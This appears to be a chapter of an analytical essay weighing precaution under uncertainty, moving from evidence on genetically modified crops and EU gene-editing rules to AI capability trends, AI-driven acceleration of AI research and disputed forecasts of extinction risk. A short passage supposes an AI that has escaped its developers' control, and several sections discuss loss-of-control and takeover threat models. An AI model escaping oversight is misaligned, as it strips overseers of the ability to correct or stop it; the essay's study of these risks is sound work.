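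On health, the committee examined the chemical composition of modified foods, animal feeding experiments, and livestock records from before and after farmers switched to modified feed. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no sign of a link between modified food and cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism, coeliac disease or food allergies. The committee concluded that the modified foods on sale were no riskier than their conventional counterparts.

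It found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. Many of the crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on these crops, and Bt fields tended to contain a greater variety of insects than sprayed fields. But weeds in many places evolved resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that most modified crops can tolerate. Genetic diversity among the major crop varieties had not declined since 1996, which is relevant to the fear that the food supply would become uniform. Yields in the United States had not grown noticeably faster since farmers switched to modified crops, although experiments showed that the new traits did protect harvests.

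Several questions remained open. Many feeding studies were too small to detect modest effects, the disease records were biased, and slow effects on health are hard to find for any food. Researchers disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer and whether its use had contributed to the decline of monarch butterflies. Most importantly for an argument about future technology, nearly all the evidence concerned two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, and the committee declined to generalise from them to genetic engineering as a whole.

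### Can a clean record answer the argument?

Taleb and colleagues are right that surviving Russian roulette does not make the game safe. Taken alone, about 30 seasons without a catastrophe are very weak evidence against a small risk of ruin. If the chance of ruin were one in 100 every season, there would still be a 74% chance of 30 safe seasons. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 99.7%. By the usual statistical standard, 30 safe seasons exclude only a risk above about 10% per season. Counting millions of hectares instead of seasons does not lower that limit, because next season will have millions of hectares too.

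The record is more informative about particular routes to ruin. If modified food were slowly poisoning people, illness should have risen faster in North America than in Europe, and it did not. If engineered genes were creating unstoppable weeds, regional disasters would probably have come before a global one. The record provides little evidence about a sudden worldwide collapse without earlier signs, but nobody has described how the present crops would cause one. A new trait that worked in a different way would need its own assessment.

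### Strict and light precaution

The European Union and the United States responded differently to the same uncertainty. European law singles out genetic engineering and requires a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone may sell a modified crop, with rules on tracing and labelling afterwards. American agencies work under older laws on food, pesticides and plants. In principle they judge the product rather than the process used to make it, though the National Academies found that two of them still decide what to regulate partly by that process. The Food and Drug Administration mostly gives companies guidance and relies on their data, which Taleb and colleagues consider far too weak.

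Light regulation has included some effective precautions against specific problems. American rules required Bt crops to contain a high dose of the toxin, and required farmers to plant refuges of ordinary crops nearby. Insects without resistance survived in the refuges and bred with the few resistant ones, which slowed the evolution of resistance. In India, pink bollworms that resist two Bt toxins are widespread in cotton, and the committee found that resistance arose where crops lacked a high dose or growers did not keep refuges.

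Europe's strict rules on genetically modified crops give Europeans little protection against the harm that Taleb and colleagues fear, because a ruin that spreads worldwide could start elsewhere, such as in Iowa. The rules make more sense as protection against local harms, or as a way to respect what consumers want. They also had the unplanned benefit of leaving western Europe as a comparison group for the health studies.

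Europe is now relaxing some of its rules. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with newer gene-editing methods fell under the 2001 law on modified organisms. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories for edited plants whose genes all come from species they could breed with. Category 1 plants stay within limits on the size and number of certain genetic changes, and breeders could also have produced them conventionally. Once authorities have verified their status, the rules treat them like conventional plants. Category 2 plants are more heavily edited and stay under the rules for modified organisms. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover all edited plants until then.

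Transgenic crops, the kind that worries Taleb, remain under the old law even after 2028. The regulation's stated reason is that they "might bear specific risks associated to the transgene", which means only that such risks are possible. It has a firmer basis for barring herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants from category 1, however small the edit, since these plants can encourage resistant weeds or harm pollinators.

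Campaigners and agricultural scientists both criticize the new boundary. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, note that the regulation invokes the precautionary principle in its first article, and argue that its criteria for category 1 are inadequate on their own. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*, list two of the reform's limitations as the exclusions from category 1 and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms. The National Academies' findings cast doubt on the limits themselves, because the committee concluded that the size of a genetic change has relatively little to do with how dangerous a plant is. It recommended that regulators look at the plant's new characteristics, the possible harm and how many people or ecosystems that harm would reach.

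## What is known about the pace and limits of AI capabilities

Regulators of genetically modified crops could draw on two decades of evidence because most of the crops carried the same two traits. AI developers replace their models every few months, so evidence about any one model soon goes out of date. The no-known-ceiling argument relies on this changing evidence for two premises, that AI is improving fast and that its capability has no known upper bound.

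### How fast AI is improving

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools and carries out many steps on its own. The index contains 240 projects from fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

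The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. The index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. Within those limits, it is good evidence of broad improvement, because people judge the work and many of the projects involve design, video or sound.

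The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon reflects how hard the tasks are for people, and agents usually finish them several times faster.

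In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. The record then was about five hours. By March a new model had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed "much too conservative". In November METR published longer tasks and new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

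The pace of AI progress is better established than the level of capability. The 95% confidence interval for the model that reached a time horizon of 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

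Multiplying task length by the same amount does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looks on a chart, but it doesn't explain away the more recent growth.

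AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

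### Where AI is still weak

The same models make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly four times each in an average of only 85.8% of the groups. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models in the study.

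If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which means errors cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models generally fail on easy questions. People given the original version of each question were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try, though nobody tested how consistent people are.

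AI's inconsistency protects people from some dangers more than others. If a plan has 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of working, and nobody can correct a failure, the plan works only 13% of the time. But a criminal who uses AI to look for a way into a computer network can often try again after each failure and needs to succeed only once.

Models also do worse on work that requires judgement. In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One new task was to design a test of AI capabilities. METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had nevertheless risen from "clearly below the bar"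 to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's records of its own work, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

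A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If agents improved at real work as fast as they have on METR's tasks, they would close it in about a year and a half. Naam argues, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October, that they are improving much more slowly. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, so the pace is still unsettled. There is much stronger evidence that agents are less capable at messy work than on tidy tests.

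### Why human ability is probably not the ceiling

Games provide direct evidence that machines can surpass people, in addition to the hardware advantages that MIRI cites. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. After three days it had passed the level of the best human players, and it won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

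Developers can copy a trained model, which nobody can do with a brilliant mathematician. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem is a question about the equations of fluid flow that human mathematicians had tried for decades to solve without success.

Go and mathematics are well suited to AI training because a computer can tell who has won a game or whether a formal proof is valid. This lets developers use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for success millions of times. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. The evidence that AI can exceed human ability is therefore very strong for tasks that a computer can check and weaker for other tasks, and it does not show how far above human ability the limit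 is.

### What might limit it

A shortage of data may limit AI capabilities. Models first learn from text and images that people have made, and the supply of high-quality material is finite. Reinforcement learning lets developers generate new training material, but mainly for tasks with checkable answers. A data shortage could therefore leave AI superhuman at programming but mediocre at managing a business.

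Energy and chips limit how large a model developers can train and how many copies they can run. These limits depend mostly on money and on how fast people can build power stations and factories. Better algorithms can also achieve more with the same chips. A fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but nobody knows at what level of capability progress would stop.

Some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. In a drug trial, researchers have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Even in AI research, testing a promising idea may require training a model, and researchers have a limited number of chips for this. Faster thinking helps researchers choose better experiments, but it can't replace every experiment.

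Physics sets the firmest limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. An AI chip now uses roughly 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation. If an operation erases about a thousand bits, chips could in principle become some 300,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. This limit caps how much ordinary computing a given supply of energy allows, but it is much too high to be reassuring.

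Nobody has shown that any of these limits would stop AI below a dangerous level. They constrain C, the highest capability AI can reach, but the values of C and of D, the dangerous level, are unknown. There is less doubt about smaller harms, because criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. For loss of control, both people who expect a shortage of data or electricity to keep AI safe and people who expect a catastrophe have to justify their view of whether the shortage would take effect soon enough.

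The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, described a wide range of outcomes as plausible by 2030. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of inputs such as data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report added that current trends were consistent with continued improvement. Evidence since its publication in February has made an early plateau look less likely, though that evidence covers less than a year of the period to 2030.

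### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

Suppose that two technologies both start at a capability of 1 and at first double in each period. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. If both follow the usual S-shaped curve, the capability after t periods is

K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2<sup>−t</sup>),

where K is the ceiling. The two technologies then develop as follows:

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
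|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 250 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |

After four periods the capabilities differ by only 13%, although one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. Measurements as uncertain as METR's could not detect such a small difference. METR does not fit S-curves to its results, partly because it has seen no sign of slowing and tiny differences in data from the early part of the curve produce "wildly different" estimates of the ceiling.

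A much higher ceiling also may not delay the slowdown by long. The technology with the lower ceiling gets halfway to its ceiling after 6.6 periods, and the one with the higher ceiling after 13.3. If a period lasts 3.6 months, as in the latest estimate of METR's doubling time, the difference is two years, so people who disagree a hundredfold about the ceiling may disagree by only that much about when growth will slow.

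Fast growth so far therefore does not show whether the ceiling lies above or below the dangerous level. A plateau in benchmark scores would not show this either. An agent's score on the Remote Labor Index is the share of projects it completes successfully, so it cannot exceed 100%, but the agent's capability might continue to grow after its score levels off.

### AI that improves AI

Modeling AI progress as an S-curve assumes a fixed ceiling and a steady initial pace. Both assumptions could fail if AI takes over the research that produces better AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this feedback loop might accelerate progress even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

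A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far doubles the quality of AI software r times, and that AI does all the research, so that twice the quality means twice as much research per month. Each doubling of quality then takes

2<sup>(1/r) − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, each takes 26% more time, because new ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. With r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five times the length of the first. That cannot happen, so some limit that the model omits would eventually take over. The model has no ceiling because its designer did not include one.

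Progress is less likely to accelerate if research also needs computing power for experiments. If the pace of research depends equally on labour and computing power, quadrupling the labour while computing power stays fixed only doubles the pace. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, instead of above 1.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimated that a combined measure of the abilities of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate was 1.4 when they included other developers'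 models. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still.)

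Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised her rough estimate to ten times because AI has already helped to use up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra warned that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

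The main uncertainty is whether AI's gains to the pace of AI progress will compound. AI could instead double the pace once without accelerating it further. After METR's assessment, Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He thinks the doubling disproves the strongest claims about a shortage of computing power, because extra labour has already helped so much, but he still considers it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later.

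This seems a fair reading of the evidence. METR's result makes the premise about speed stronger than it was when AI improved along a steady trend. But it doesn't measure r at the point where AI does all the research, which no company has reached.

### Limits on what AI can change

Even a highly capable AI might change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

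The argument gives a reason to expect limits on AI's effects, but not on its capabilities. For example, AI might design a promising drug in a day, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials. In their 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

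Others argue that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the bottlenecks. It might simulate drug trials accurately enough to shorten them, persuade officials to change the rules, or do the work of an organisation that was slow to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues reply that proponents of this view often ignore the bottlenecks by treating superintelligence as all-powerful. They agree that people should look for ways to speed up drug testing, but think this means reforming institutions as well as improving AI.

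Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so these figures are weak evidence of how soon the larger changes will come.

Bottlenecks also slow some harms much more than others. Employers who want to replace their staff with AI must first reorganise the work, and customers, courts and unions may resist. A group that uses AI to attack a power grid does not need their cooperation. An AI that had escaped its developers' control would not need it either, though it would still need computers to run on and some way to affect the physical world.

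## The dispute over what uncertainty about AI implies

Nobody knows how capable AI will become or what level of capability would be catastrophic. Some people think this ignorance discredits forecasts of doom, while others think it discredits assurances of safety. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made the case against worrying in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), which quotes Cowen at length. (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution.)

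### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that going ahead with fire was a good decision on the whole even though fire kills people. He expected AI to be just as hard to foresee. He concluded that human extinction was "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and that society should "take the plunge".

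Alexander reduced this argument to the claim that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore will be fine, which he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". If astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, but it would be foolish to conclude that the ship was harmless.

Alexander then looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions almost never threaten humanity, so people should start with a very low estimate of the risk and raise it only for strong reasons. Alexander answered that the starting estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past events that people treat as comparable. A sceptic can cite a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, none of which killed everyone, while a worrier can cite about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human-like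 species replaced an earlier one. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis".

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how far apart the two sides are. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at (s + 1) / (n + 2). That gives about 1% for the hundred inventions (1/102) and 93% for the species (13/14). Giving the species 10% of the weight and the inventions 90% yields about 10%, so the answer depends mostly on the weights, which neither list supplies. The species probably deserve little weight, since none of them designed its successor and nobody knows that each newcomer killed off the one before. But the inventions are an imperfect comparison too, since none of them could carry out plans of its own.

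Cowen might instead have meant that each possible future must be improbable because there are so many. Alexander pointed out that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or might only want some uranium for their reactor. A writer who thought of 99 such stories could put the chance that the aliens kill everyone at 1%. But the stories are not equally likely or equally specific, so that figure would reflect only how many the writer had thought of.

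Or Cowen might have meant that people should treat an unproved danger as impossible. Alexander compared this to doctors saying there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people before anyone had studied the question.

None of these versions includes what may be Cowen's best point. It is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a complicated society might cope, so people who keep speculating about AI will tend to become more pessimistic whatever the truth is. This bias is plausible, but Cowen did not say how much to allow for it. Disaster stories about mirror bacteria are just as easy to tell, but biologists could support each step.

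Cowen also argued that societies have done well by letting inventors proceed without knowing the results, and should continue to do so. This is a reasonable lesson from technologies whose damage people could repair. It is a weaker guide when a single failure could kill everyone, because only survivors can consult the record, and their record will never include such a failure. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen added that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom because of an uncertain danger.

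The starship example refutes the idea that uncertainty makes people safe, but it doesn't show that uncertainty puts them in danger. The ship is alarming because people do know that its builders can cross interstellar space and could probably do great damage if they wanted to. A faint, unexplained radio signal would be equally mysterious but much less frightening.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

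Alexander also proposed that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Under this rule, anyone who gives another figure must be relying on some knowledge.

Alexander's rule gives different answers depending on how people divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", each gets 50%. If they are "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", giving each 50% adds up to 150%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. Sharing the probability equally would reduce each to a third. Alexander had rightly objected to treating stories about aliens as equally likely, but his own rule treats two stories that way.

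The same problem arises with an unknown ceiling. Suppose that AI will eventually do a certain kind of work at somewhere between 1 and 10,000 times human speed, and that anything above 100 times is dangerous. A job that takes a person 10,000 minutes, or about a week, will then take AI between 1 and 10,000 minutes, and a time below 100 minutes is dangerous. Someone who knows nothing more might treat all speeds as equally likely, or all times, or every doubling of speed:

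| What the person treats as equally likely | Chance that AI passes the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| Every speed from 1 to 10,000 times human | 99% |
| Every doubling of speed within that range | 50% |
| Every time from 1 to 10,000 minutes | 1% |

All three rows describe the same ignorance about the same ceiling, so ignorance alone cannot favour one of these figures over the others.

In Alexander's defence, he offered the rule for statements that mean nothing to the person judging them, and nobody is that ignorant about AI. He put the chance of extinction at 33% at the time, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot. His more modest claim that people who call the risk low need a reason beyond uncertainty holds up, though people who call it high need one too.

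The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but wrote that "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point". He is right, and this is a good answer to anyone who is sure that AI will stop near human level. But it does not make a very high ceiling more likely than a moderate one.

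### Are the forecasts good enough for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object to governments acting on people's probabilities of extinction by AI. A government that restricts the release of AI models, for example, burdens the people who would have used them and owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. They consider how a forecaster might provide that explanation.

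Most risk forecasters start from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used past extinctions of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these indicates whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

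A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physicists can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control it.

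Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot show skill at judging very rare events. People might otherwise rely on good records when they have no past cases or theory to go on. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

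These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only the thousand or so about events with a true probability below 1% would matter, because the forecasters would agree on the rest. Bad judgement about rare events can therefore be detected in principle. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion still holds.

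They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. The way forecasts are scored may add to the bias. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster with a wide range in mind may report the upper end.

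### What the forecasters say

Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

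There are several newer estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives his own estimate.

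| Forecaster | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | At least 10%, according to more than half |
| AI systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

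Averaging these figures would make no sense because they refer to different outcomes over different periods. Still, the forecasters plainly disagree. The AI systems put the chance of a billion deaths by 2030 at less than 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate unless nearly all the danger comes after 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

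Forecasters agree more about smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists' expectations of AI's impact had risen within the previous nine months.

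*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025, and found that specialists and superforecasters had done equally well overall. But AI progress surprised both groups. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given the advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the extinction figures at all to prefer those of the superforecasters. These results weaken that advice, though someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve may still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

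### Vague words and unreliable numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers are still making forecasts. "Negligible" also expresses a probability, and readers interpret such words very differently. Alexander made the same complaint about Cowen's "distant possibility", which might have meant 1% or 33%.

Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of this kind themselves. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, and that they will argue for this elsewhere. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

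Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit freedom. This principle provides no evidence about the danger. It also assumes that developers impose nothing on anyone else. Someone who thinks AI might kill her could equally demand that developers justify exposing her to that risk.

Defenders also say that forecasts of smaller events can help test forecasts of larger ones. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance, and the worrier an 80% chance, that a cyberattack that relies on AI will shut down the American power grid for a day by an agreed date. If the attack happens, an observer who had trusted both equally should trust the worrier 80 times as much as the sceptic. If it doesn't, the observer should trust the sceptic about five times as much as the worrier, since the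 sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the worrier only 20%.

This works only if the two forecasts depend on the same beliefs. The worrier might understand power grids well and still be wrong about extinction. The sceptic also would not have to concede much, because by the rules of probability, an event that he had given a 1% chance can raise his estimate of extinction at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000.

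Forecasts of unusual events can be useful. On the website Metaculus, forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators still said it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars between neighbouring countries have many precedents, and the forecasters could watch troops gather at the border.

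Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a better forecast of the probability of doom would not be enough to choose a policy, because a government also needs to know how much the policy would *reduce* the risk. For an asteroid, everyone can agree what would happen if people did nothing. "Doing nothing" is harder to define for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable so that customers will buy them. Two people who both estimate a 10% chance of doom may be assuming quite different amounts of safety work.

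In Harford's business example, a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have helped the company prepare for laptops and game consoles.

### Who is entitled to state a probability?

Some of the disagreement is about when people may state a probability at all. Many of those most worried about AI give whatever figure their best model of the situation implies, even if it is 90%. Others think nobody can justify such a confident figure about distant or unfamiliar things, because the hardest part of thinking about the future is knowing which questions to ask. People often call this doubt Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

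To someone with Knightian standards, "90%" sounds like a claim to extraordinary foresight, so the conversation turns from AI to how much anyone can know. A worried speaker could avoid this by saying she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. One listener might take that to mean 10% and another 90%, but both could ask for her reasons.

Doubt about a model does not necessarily make the outlook better, however. Suppose that a model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and that someone thinks the model is as likely to be wrong as right. If she would otherwise put the chance at 1%, her overall estimate is

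0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 1% ≈ 46%.

If she would otherwise put it at 50%, the result is 70%. If she gives the model only a 10% chance of being right, the two results become about 10% and 54%. The less she trusts the model, the more her answer depends on what she would believe without it, which brings back the dispute over reference classes.

People who appeal to uncertainty should be able to say where it comes from. In pinball, for instance, each bounce magnifies tiny errors, so a physicist can show that nobody could use one observation to predict the ball's path beyond a certain number of bounces. No one has shown anything similar about the loss of control over AI. People can also control some things they can't predict, as a good pinball player does by watching the ball and reacting. This offers some hope for controlling AI, as long as people can see what it is doing and have time to respond.

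### Resilience or a pause

People with very different estimates of the risk from AI sometimes want similar policies. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026) writes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", but that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban.

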